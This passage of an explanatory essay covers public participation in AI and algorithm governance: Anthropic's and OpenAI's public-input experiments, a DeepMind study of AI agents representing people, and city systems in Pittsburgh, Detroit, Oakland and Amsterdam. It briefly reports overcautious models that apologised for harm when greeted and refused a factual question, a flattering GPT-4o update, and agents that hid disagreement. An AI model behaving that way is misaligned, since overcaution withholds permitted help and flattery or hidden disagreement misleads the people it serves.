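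This stops a large group from outvoting a smaller one, but only if the smaller group votes differently enough for Polis to detect it. A few dozen disabled participants, for example, would probably be spread across both groups. The measure also excludes the most contested questions. Participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and about the opposite rule, so neither statement was included. The researchers also didn't ask what the model should do when two accepted principles conflict.

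Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that this took many judgement calls. For instance, Anthropic merged duplicates, which discarded evidence of how many people cared about an idea, and it wasn't sure this was the right choice. Early versions of the model were also so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for their harmful previous responses. Staff fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight, a decision the public had no part in.

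### How the public's model compared

Anthropic trained two small models with the same data and settings, one on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's own. The two documents shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

The models scored almost equally on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school maths (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes to answer ambiguous questions. The difference was especially clear for disability and physical appearance, though Anthropic described it as small overall. The constitutions are the likely cause, because the models differed only in that respect.

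The evidence on harmful answers is less clear. When people tried to provoke the models and compared their answers, the standard model's Elo rating was 22 points higher, which means it won about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe the rating as a measure of harmlessness in their text, which would favour the standard model, but label it "harmfulness" in their table, which would favour the public's model. They call the gap barely statistically significant, whereas Anthropic reported no significant difference. The experiment therefore supports a claim about reduced stereotyping but not one about safety in general.

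The public's model's answers to opinion polls were also 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give opinions more often. People can want a chatbot to be impartial without being impartial themselves, so this isn't necessarily a failure. The model was more forthcoming on questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the standard model refused to answer. The researchers had no direct test of how closely either model followed its constitution.

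Neither account reports that Anthropic released the public's model as a product. At the time, Claude relied on the constitution that Anthropic's employees had put together. In its model card for Claude 3, the company later credited the project for one added principle on respect for disability rights. So the public had some influence on a deployed model, but Anthropic chose which of the public's ideas to use.

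### OpenAI asks about answers instead of rules

In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US, to rank possible answers to prompts on which reasonable people might disagree (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants didn't read the Model Spec. All of them could read English, though they could write their explanations in their own language.

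OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. It was lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure probably makes the Model Spec look somewhat more popular than it is. The document leaves a lot open to interpretation, and OpenAI had already used data about human preferences to train the model that interpreted it. Where the text was vague, the model may have picked answers people tend to like.

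OpenAI used both a researcher and an automated system to turn disagreements into proposed changes. The researcher picked up subtler points, such as participants' concern about indirect signs that a user was suicidal, but an automated system can handle far more responses. Staff then reviewed the proposals. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, lists the main outcomes. OpenAI accepted a clarification that its models may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, including content about a particular politician or party, as long as it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their characteristics. Many participants supported a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI deferred it until it had better safeguards. Many also wanted more tailored political content, which OpenAI refused to allow because of the risk of targeting individuals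 on a large scale.

On both proposals that OpenAI held back, participants wanted fewer restrictions than the company did. OpenAI had a good reason for caution, because participants judged one answer at a time. A political message written for one undecided voter may look harmless, but a system that writes a different one for each of a million voters could be dangerous, so doing what participants wanted could have made the model less safe. But only OpenAI judged whether its reasons were good, and it didn't go back to participants to check that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

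A single survey may also go out of date. Many of the teams that OpenAI had funded to test democratic methods found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next (OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*).

### Public input in 2026

OpenAI published more from the same study in January 2026. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 criteria that participants had rated or written for judging answers to 986 prompts. For a question about universal basic income, participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some wanted no moral commentary, while others wanted the answer to point out men's power over women.

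A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, which makes it easier to use but favours the dominant views. Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions with 982 people, some of them new to the project. When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An internal version of GPT-5 that complied more often with harmful requests scored lowest of the five models tested, so the criteria seem to reflect some concern for safety. OpenAI presents the scores as a diagnostic tool and has not promised to raise them, but outsiders can use the data to see which of the crowd's wishes a model fails to meet.

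Public input can also shape a model directly, without a behaviour document. In *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), 30 community organizations in Montréal spent two years helping to build a set of 37,710 comparisons between pictures of public spaces, which Mushkani used to adjust an image generator. Residents then made 2,100 judgements, of which 700 favoured the adjusted model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. When residents had a preference, they chose the adjusted model 70% of the time, but they had no preference in more than half of all cases.

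### Sending an AI agent to speak for you

Consultations take up people's time, and some involve technical or confidential matters. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested a possible alternative, in which an AI agent interviews someone and then argues on that person's behalf. They analysed results from 746 Americans, recruited online to match the population by age, gender, race and political affiliation.

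Participants divided a budget among four priorities. For deepfakes, the priorities were detection tools, public education, punishment for people who post them, and a right to have deepfakes removed. Each participant tried three processes in random order, on randomly chosen topics.

| Process | What the person did | How the budget emerged | Satisfaction (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued with four AI agents playing other people | An AI writer revised a draft after each round | 7.6 |
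| AI representative | Gave an interview to an agent | Five agents argued while an AI writer revised a draft | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to an AI | The AI decided alone, also using four mock interviews | 6.1 |

In the study's headline result, representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire after each process, in which representatives scored 0.26 above the single AI on a standardized scale and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. The share was lower on the study's two other measures of satisfaction, at 58% when people compared the three processes at the end and 40% in ratings made during the processes. The fairness result is stronger because representatives and direct discussion did not differ significantly in perceived fairness.

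"Direct discussion" also meant one person among AI agents, so the study didn't compare representatives with a real citizens' panel. Participants split evenly on whether they would prefer a representative or a discussion with other humans. Most thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt their agent had been "steamrolled". People changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after speaking for themselves, slightly more than the 13.9 points after sending an agent. This may be a small sign that people who send an agent miss some of the arguments.

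### Which agents got their way

The evidence about influence comes from separate experiments with simulated people. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions in which they randomly varied each agent's instructions. They measured influence by how similar the final budget was to the one the agent's simulated person wanted. To calculate similarity, they added up the differences across the four priorities and subtracted half the total from 100. If a person wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

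Agents had more influence when they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact numbers, and when they spoke later in a round. Of the five underlying models tested, Claude Opus 5 gained the most influence and Mistral Large the least. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

These effects can each be about half as large as the benefit of having a representative at all. In a repeat of the experiment using only Gemini models, the final budget was 6.2 points closer to a simulated person's wishes if that person had an agent in the group. Each extra 10 words per message added 0.36 points, so going from 5 words to 100 would add about 3.4. Going from the most to the least cooperative setting would add about 3.1. If the two effects add together, a talkative, uncooperative agent would gain its owner about twice as much as an average agent does.

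A fair system would therefore have to give everyone the same model and limit how much each agent can write. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets but haven't tested them. Satisfaction surveys wouldn't reveal the problem, because participants with less cooperative agents tended to like being represented more, relative to speaking for themselves. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people would manipulate such a system.

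Agents may also hide disagreement. The researchers first had agents write rules for swarms of AI agents, and they reached agreement at the earliest possible point in all 1,000 discussions. Of the resulting policies, 916 required human approval for some actions. The researchers switched to budgets because dividing a fixed sum forces agents to choose.

### Liking the process and being safer

Participants often rate these exercises highly. *What are human values* (2024) tried another way of collecting values from 500 Americans, and 89% felt well represented and 89% thought the result was fair. These ratings matter if people have a right to a say in how AI behaves, and people may accept a rule more readily if they think the process was fair. But high ratings aren't evidence that the rule prevents harm, since trial users were also satisfied with the flattering GPT-4o update.

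The DeepMind study didn't measure whether any budget would have reduced the danger from deepfakes or bioweapons, and no government or company had to adopt the results. Its proposal to use agents in confidential discussions is also untested, and people would find it harder to check what their agents had said for them in those discussions. Of the studies here, Collective Constitutional AI comes closest to a safety result, because its researchers changed a model's rules, tested it, and found less stereotyping.

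### Who can challenge the company's decision

Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that consultation isn't enough if the company controls it. The company can leave contentious subjects off the agenda, invite people who don't represent everyone affected, and decide which recommendations are feasible. A vote may also miss a threat that is serious for a small group but invisible to the majority, a problem that is worse if groups judge harm differently.

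Cohen and Suzor's remedy is public contestability, which means that people outside an AI company can challenge its decisions and the company has to respond. They identify three conditions for this. People need to be able to organize, so that they can share the cost of a challenge and turn individual complaints into demands. Power must be separated, so that the company isn't the only judge of its own decisions. Challengers also need sources of information other than the company. Possible mechanisms include collective bargaining over data, legal action and independent audits. Cohen and Suzor don't want every decision to be equally open to challenge, since a medical system and an image generator affect different people.

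OpenAI argues that publishing its rules already opens them to criticism. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a public reference point that people can use to understand, criticize and help improve the company's approach, and says OpenAI is investing in ways to collect public feedback. OpenAI also argues that its reviewers must consider risks that don't show up in a survey, and that letting users personalize a chatbot reduces the need for everyone to agree on one set of rules.

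Publication does help, because anyone can then compare a model's behaviour with its developer's stated rules, much as hackers at DEF CON compared OLMo with its model card. OpenAI and Anthropic also released data from their consultations, so an outsider could test whether a different cut-off would have produced a different constitution. Publication therefore partly meets the condition about information. But it does not separate powers, because a critic who finds a bad decision can only ask the same company to reconsider. François and colleagues, who included staff from Google DeepMind and Meta, likewise concluded in 2025 that the communities most affected by AI harms had too few ways to take part.

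The right to challenge a decision wouldn't always make AI safer, though. The people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o were well organized and had a real grievance, but the model they wanted back was worse at recognizing a child in crisis. An outside body hearing their appeal would have needed the power to make OpenAI give more notice, and the evidence and independence to reject their main demand.

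## Residents and government algorithms in Pittsburgh, Detroit, Oakland and Amsterdam

Residents can stop using a chatbot they dislike, but they can't opt out of a score that a county gives their family or a camera that the police watch. They do have some leverage that a company's customers lack, because they can vote officials out, press for ordinances and sue over violations of their constitutional rights.

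Officials in Allegheny County (which includes Pittsburgh), Detroit, Oakland and Amsterdam all consulted people about systems for scoring or watching residents.

| Place | System | Who took part, and when | What critics wanted | Who could refuse | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | Risk score for families reported to a child-welfare hotline | Staff, service providers, advocacy groups and a judge, from early in the project | Not to treat poverty as a sign of danger | The county | No documented change |
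| Detroit | Face recognition for police | Residents at council hearings, after police had adopted it | An end to its use | The city council | Contract extended in 2020, ordinance in 2021, court-enforced limits in 2024 |
| Oakland | Police surveillance technology of all kinds | A commission of volunteers, before each council vote | A say before the city buys anything | The city council | Review became compulsory |
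| Amsterdam | Risk score for welfare applications | A council of benefit recipients and advocates, during development | An end to the project | The city executive | Some variables removed, then a pilot, then cancellation in 2023 |

For *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) studied 22 documents on the American cases, including contracts, evaluations, ordinances and minutes. In each, they looked at whose voices appear, what words describe residents' input, how officials justify their decisions, where residents' views appear and what is missing. Both researchers coded the documents and settled disagreements by discussion, but they don't report how often they agreed, so the results are a careful interpretation rather than a measurement.

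### A score for families in Pittsburgh

Allegheny County began using its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone calls the child-welfare hotline to report suspected maltreatment, the tool scores the family's risk from data the county already has. A worker considers the score when deciding whether the county should look into the report.

In its published answers to common questions, the county says that community engagement is a priority and that it held six meetings about the project, three of them early on with "key external stakeholders". An evaluation lists the stakeholders as department staff, caseworkers, supervisors, agency leaders, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The families whose data the tool scores don't appear as participants in any of the documents that Pandey and Saxena read. Advocacy groups may have spoken for these families,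 but their members weren't the ones who might lose a child. A parent may have attended a meeting, but if so, the documents don't record what the parent said.

According to the evaluation, people at the meetings asked whether the tool would collect or share new data about families, and presenters answered that it used only data the county already owned. Some families had a more basic objection, that the tool treats being poor as a sign of being a dangerous parent. Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues heard this in research with affected families, published in 2019. One co-author, Vaithianathan, had also been the lead author of the report on the tool's development, so the objection reached someone close to the tool, but only after the county had started using it.

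The county also commissioned an ethics review, in which Dare and Gambrill argued in 2017 that it was hard to imagine an ethical case against using the most accurate instrument available. Accuracy matters because a less accurate instrument leaves more children in danger and sends investigators to more innocent families. But their argument compares better scores with worse ones and rests on the assumption that the county should score families in the first place. Pandey and Saxena found that neither the ethics review nor the county's 2024 evaluation addressed the separate question of whether poverty should count against a parent.

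The evaluation did examine racial disparities, which are easier to measure. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues reported in 2022 that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the rates at which the county followed up calls about Black and white children. Workers cut this to 9% by using their own judgement.

### Hearings on face recognition in Detroit

Detroit's Project Green Light is a network of cameras, many of them at businesses, that send video to the police. In 2017 the police added face recognition under a contract with DataWorks Plus, which they signed without public input or the city council's approval. When residents later spoke about it at council hearings, they were asking the city to give up a system it already had.

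On 29 September 2020, the council voted to extend the contract. Tawana Petty, a local organizer, had told members that the technology was racially biased and that Detroit was using it on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Council member James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool.

Pandey and Saxena argue that the council turned Petty's statement about racism into one preference among several, which the others could then outweigh. Tate may equally have understood the point and disagreed with it. Pandey and Saxena's source for the exchange is a news story from the radio station WDET, so it can't show how the city's minutes described what Petty said. They also list the police department's 2019 face recognition policy and a July 2019 draft of it among their documents, but they don't compare the two, which would have tested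 more directly whether public comments changed anything.

The hearings didn't stop the contract, but years of organizing outside them led the council to pass an ordinance in 2021. It requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police can deploy new surveillance technology, except in "exigent circumstances", meaning emergencies. Petty objected that the police would decide what counts as an emergency and that the council would approve extensions behind closed doors.

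### What a lawsuit changed

Robert Williams, a Black man, was one of three people whom Detroit police wrongfully arrested after using face recognition. Software had picked out his driver's licence photo as a likely match for a man in a 2018 security video from a watch shop, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Williams sued in April 2021. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* says that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, showed that the police had no policy on face recognition when they used it in his case and hadn't trained officers in its dangers.

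The city settled in June 2024. Besides the $300,000 payment, ACLU of Michigan lists these main terms:

- **Arrests:** Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a photo lineup that directly follows one.
- **Lineups:** Police may not put someone in a lineup on the strength of a face recognition lead unless independent and reliable evidence also links that person to the crime.
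- **Training:** Officers must learn about the technology's risks, including its higher error rate for people of colour.
- **Audit:** The department must review every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The rule on lineups addresses the risk that a witness will repeat the software's mistake. The software searches for faces that resemble the culprit's, so an innocent person it picks will probably look like the culprit. A witness who then chooses that person from a set of photos may be reacting to the same resemblance. Police would seem to have two pieces of evidence when they have little more than one. The ACLU of Michigan says in *Facial Recognition* that such lineups led to each of Detroit's wrongful arrests involving the technology.

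A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. During that time, the city may not weaken the protections and must tell the ACLU of Michigan about any change before adopting it (ACLU, 2024). The lawsuit thus made the new rules difficult to undo, but it was only partly responsible for creating them. The department had already changed its policies on lineups and face recognition after another wrongful arrest, that of Porcha Woodruff, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) also includes lineup rules that the city's police commissioners had approved a month earlier.

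Even so, litigation achieved far more than the hearings had. The council could listen to a warning about misidentification and vote the other way, but once the city was sued, it had to produce its records, risked losing money and ended up under a judge's supervision. However, people had to go through a wrongful arrest before they could sue over one.

The settlement also didn't give residents what they had asked for. Williams welcomed the safeguards but said he would prefer the police to "not use it at all". A court can remedy an arrest made without proper evidence, but it is much less likely to act on a general objection to surveillance in a majority-Black city. The new rules also don't prove that wrongful arrests have become rarer. The audit, which the department had 180 days to complete, could help people arrested earlier, because the department must tell prosecutors about any case that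 rested only on a face recognition lead, with or without a lineup. Those people would still depend on prosecutors to tell their lawyers.

### Oakland makes review compulsory

Residents of Oakland organized against a surveillance centre at the city's port, and in January 2016 the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers. Under a later ordinance, amended in 2021, the commission reviews each proposed purchase of surveillance technology of any kind. The city council may approve a purchase only after considering the commission's recommendation and deciding that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil rights are protected. The police must also report each year on how they use their surveillance technology. By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed a law of this kind.

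Residents therefore have only partial control over the process. The elected council must consider the commission's advice but can reject it. This would count as placation on Arnstein's ladder if officials didn't have to wait for the advice. The rules have an exception for urgent circumstances, which people who had campaigned for the ordinance immediately recognized as a loophole. The commission also had no full-time staff to gather information from city departments. In 2021 the group Secure Justice went to court, alleging that the police and the city attorney's office had broken the ordinance by not providing documents the commission had requested.

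Pandey and Saxena don't describe any purchase that the commission blocked or altered. Their evidence that residents gained power is mostly the wording of the law. The lawsuit adds a little evidence, because the ordinance gave critics a law they could accuse the police of breaking. Still, a right to documents is less useful if volunteers have to sue to get them.

### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena call their explanation for these cases the legibility trap. It draws on the political scientist James Scott's idea that states simplify society into categories they can administer. An agency that has to show it consulted people needs records, such as attendance figures, coded comments and lists of meetings, and it usually decides what those records will contain before anyone has spoken. The records may have a category for a resident's request for better data security but none for the objection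 that the system shouldn't exist, so the most challenging views are left out. Unlike participation-washing, this can happen when nobody is trying to look good. Their explanation also implies that keeping more detailed records won't help if the categories stay the same.

They add that being ignored repeatedly is a harm in itself, because it wears down people's ability to act politically. Their main evidence is Petty's remark about being "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning. One organizer's remark can't establish a general theory, and long campaigns are tiring even when they succeed. Still, exhausting critics is a practical risk, because the city will hear fewer warnings.

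Allegheny County's own account fits the theory well because it includes how many meetings the county held but not what people said about the idea of scoring families. Detroit fits less well, because opponents made their demands publicly and the council voted them down. Better minutes would hardly have changed that vote. The simpler explanation is that officials heard the demands and had the power to refuse them.

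Pandey and Saxena present Oakland as an example of how residents can partly escape the trap. They compare a sentence from Allegheny County's list of questions and answers, which describes the county's own efforts, with one from Oakland's ordinance, which tells the city council what it must do. The contrast partly reflects the choice of documents, since any ordinance imposes duties and any agency leaflet describes the agency's efforts. Detroit's 2021 ordinance would be a fairer comparison. It also requires a council vote and makes an exception for emergencies, so these features can't explain why Oakland's residents would have more control than Detroit's.

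The study identifies four conditions that Oakland met: the power to refuse was written into law before any particular dispute arose, the reviewing body was independent of the police, the agency had to justify its request, and it had to report every year. Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions matter most. The Detroit settlement, which came after the period the study's Detroit documents cover, lends some support to the general idea, because the police accepted lasting limits when an outside body had legal authority over them.

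Pandey and Saxena also say they would be proved wrong by a case in which good collaborative design, without any outside legal authority, gave residents real control over a government AI system already in use. They found no such case. Amsterdam, which isn't in their study, is a useful test because its officials did almost everything that guides to responsible AI recommend.

### Amsterdam consults the people it will score

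Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators could demand bank records or visit applicants' homes, and more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real errors, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Officials knew the danger of getting this wrong because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, in a scandal that involved a risk-scoring algorithm.

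Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) explains how the model worked. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender and nationality. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Staff then checked whether each flagged application needed investigating, and a different employee made the final decision on the benefit.

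The city's data protection officials and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, did not. City staff presented the plan to it in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. openresearch.amsterdam, a city website, records three objections:

- **Bias:** Using facts such as year of birth to predict fraud was discriminatory.
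- **Proportion:** The city would be processing a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregular applications. The council's letter put fraud at about 3% of applications.
- **Control:** The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic oversight.

The city removed age and reduced the number of variables, but continued the project. The council, which could only advise, stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported the idea because there was "too much emotion" in the group. Other evidence suggests that the council's view was not unusual. In a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, even a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and didn't change their basic rejection of it.

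The city's website only partly fits the legibility trap, because it openly reports that the council wanted the project to end. But officials acted on the objections that let them continue the project. They dropped a variable, which improved the model, but didn't accept the argument about proportion, which would have meant having no model at all.

### Four ways to measure bias

The journalists at Lighthouse Reports examined the model with the city's cooperation. Privacy law kept the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

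| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted the groups to bear the burden of needless investigations equally.

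No model that makes mistakes can satisfy every such measure if the groups' true error rates differ. Suppose that 20 of 100 applications from group A and 10 of 100 from group B contain serious errors. In each group, a model finds half of the errors, and half of its flags are wrong. It therefore flags 20 people in group A, 10 of them wrongly, and 10 in group B, 5 of them wrongly. Its flags are equally reliable for both groups, yet people in group A are twice as likely to face a needless investigation. To equalize that risk, the city would have to accept flags that are more reliable for one group, or a model that finds a larger share of one group's errors.

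In May 2022, the city tested the original model on recent applications and found that it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the opposite for applications that hadn't needed investigation. This almost eliminated the difference between the two nationality groups, but it didn't help men, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned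 that the model might still be unfair to people who belonged to two groups at once, such as migrant women.

### What happened in the pilot

Amsterdam tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications between April and August 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, while the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. The biases had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

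One likely reason for the extra investigations is that the training data differed so much from the real applications. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applications. Suppose a model flags 60% of the applications that need investigating and 26% of those that don't. If half of 100 applications need investigating, it flags 30 correctly and 13 wrongly. If only 7 do, it flags about 4 correctly and 24 wrongly. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the score needed for a flag, but doesn't think that would explain the reversed bias.

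On its website, the city gives a more favourable account, saying that the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias test was inconclusive. Neither account compares the model with caseworkers on the same applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, this was impossible because the model had replaced the caseworkers' initial screening during the pilot.

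The city called the bias test inconclusive, which is plausible because the pilot was small. If half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a 22% relative difference, that would be 80 men and about 98 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If both rates were twice as high, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the resulting one only about one time in thirty. The figures are reason to suspect bias against women, but a larger trial might have shown a different pattern again.

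### Why Amsterdam stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. Staff had seen the same results, but some wanted about another year to improve the model. Groot Wassink later told the city council that it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticize him. Officials had not told the elected council about the project until the month they planned to start the pilot. The council agreed with Groot Wassink's decision in April 2024.

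The pilot data influenced Amsterdam's decision to end the project more than the Participation Council's advice did. The city had that advice in March 2022 and continued the project for another 20 months. It carried on when the adjusted model looked fair in testing, and it would probably have kept going if the pilot had gone well. By the time it stopped, it had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

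The inconclusive result could also have justified more testing, but Groot Wassink decided that the city had to be sure the model didn't discriminate, and it couldn't be. Critics probably made that strict standard more likely. De Zwart had formally advised the city to stop in early November, and members of the city council had also questioned the project. The childcare scandal would have made any politician cautious, so it is impossible to say how much the Participation Council added. The question of certainty was already under discussion in October, when the city executive answered a report from its auditors. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the executive rejected a ban on algorithms but promised to require its own approval for high-risk ones and to discuss with the city council how far it could rule out bias.

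The city is only partly right when it says on its website that participation played a crucial role in developing the model and that politicians' final concerns matched those of the Participation Council. The council's warning about bias turned out to be well founded, but the city never accepted its argument that checking everyone to catch about 3% was disproportionate, and a fairer model would not have answered that objection.

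Amsterdam doesn't disprove Pandey and Saxena's theory, because residents never controlled the system and the city was only testing it. It does show that an agency can take on the burden of proving its system fair without an ordinance like Oakland's, if its leaders expect mistakes to hurt them politically. A city with a different alderman, or no recent scandal, might have used the same results to ask for another year.

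The public record also makes it hard to learn why Amsterdam gave up the tool. Its entry in the Dutch government's register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, marks it as out of use but still describes the model as treating most groups more equally than the existing process and judging applications better than staff do. The entry doesn't mention the pilot's results. People outside the development team can fill in some of what such entries leave out. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked eight people from a Dutch city's staff, ombudsmen's offices and civil society organisations to examine another welfare tool. They identified dangers missing from its register entry, including that people might be unable to challenge a wrong decision.

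Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) abolished the Participation Council two months after the pilot ended, saying that an evaluation had found the system wasn't working properly. Nothing in the decision connects the abolition to Smart Check. A new advisory council has since replaced it. Under rules that Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) adopted, the new council has at most twelve seats, and at least six should go to benefit recipients or their organizations.

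Caseworkers again decide which applications to investigate, using the process that the city's own analysis found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the group had always considered that process discriminatory. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

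## Drafting the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

From July 2024 to July 2025, many people and organizations commented on drafts of a code of practice for the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and other general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The group was much larger than Amsterdam's Participation Council, which advised one city on one algorithm. The code explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Because it went through several versions, readers can trace a charity's or a company's demand from one to the next.

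### Why a voluntary code matters

Lawmakers added the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models late, after ChatGPT had become popular, and left much of the detail to others. Every developer of such a model must document it and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, dangers serious enough to affect society as a whole, such as help with making biological weapons. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* describes how the code turns these duties into twelve commitments in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

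Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the Act either way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other methods. MediaLaws says that signing creates a legal presumption of compliance, but the Commission's page contains no such promise. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) reports that the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, also offered signatories a year's grace and more leniency on fines.

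The wording matters because if the code leaves out a risk, a company can ignore that risk and still have a good argument that it is obeying the law.

### How the drafting worked

The AI Office published an open call for participants on 30 July 2024. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online plenary that September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They then divided into four working groups. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and only they wrote the text, though everyone else could comment on it.

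The chairs published the first draft on 14 November and gave participants two weeks to respond. The European Commission counted 354 written submissions. The second draft came out on 19 December, three weeks after comments closed, so the chairs had to get through about 17 submissions a day, including weekends, while rewriting the code. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they acknowledged the "short timeframe" and warned that they might not yet have got to passages that hadn't changed. A third draft followed on 11 March 2025, with comments due by 30 March. The chairs delivered the final text on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

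Working group members could answer polls, submit written questions, fill in a questionnaire or apply to speak. Each group had about 300 members, but MediaLaws reports that only ten preselected people could speak at a meeting.

### Who took part

*Democracy and Electoral Processes*, by EPD, a European network of pro-democracy groups, reports that civil society organisations made up 11% of participants and industry nearly half. These shares don't show how much influence each group had. Industry also doesn't have a single set of interests, since it can include firms that build products on other companies' models and want more information from the developers. The figure of 1,000 makes participation look broader than it was, because it counts individuals from nearly 400 organisations.

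Google told the European Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true numerically, since only about 30 companies were on the reported list of developers invited to separate workshops with the chairs. But those workshops gave developers a way to influence the text that the other 350 or so organizations didn't have. The first took place before the chairs had written anything, and the Commission says the first draft drew on it.

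Article 56 of the Act allows the AI Office to invite developers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, whereas civil society organisations, academics and others "may support the process". The code must take account of the interests of everyone concerned, including affected people, but the article doesn't give them a right to take part in drafting it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, in which civil society got a place in the process that the law hadn't guaranteed and developers got direct access.

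### The charge of sham participation

The harshest criticism came on 30 April 2025 from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, and its partner LobbyControl. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* called the process "Potemkin participation", meaning a façade. It drew on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, some anonymous.

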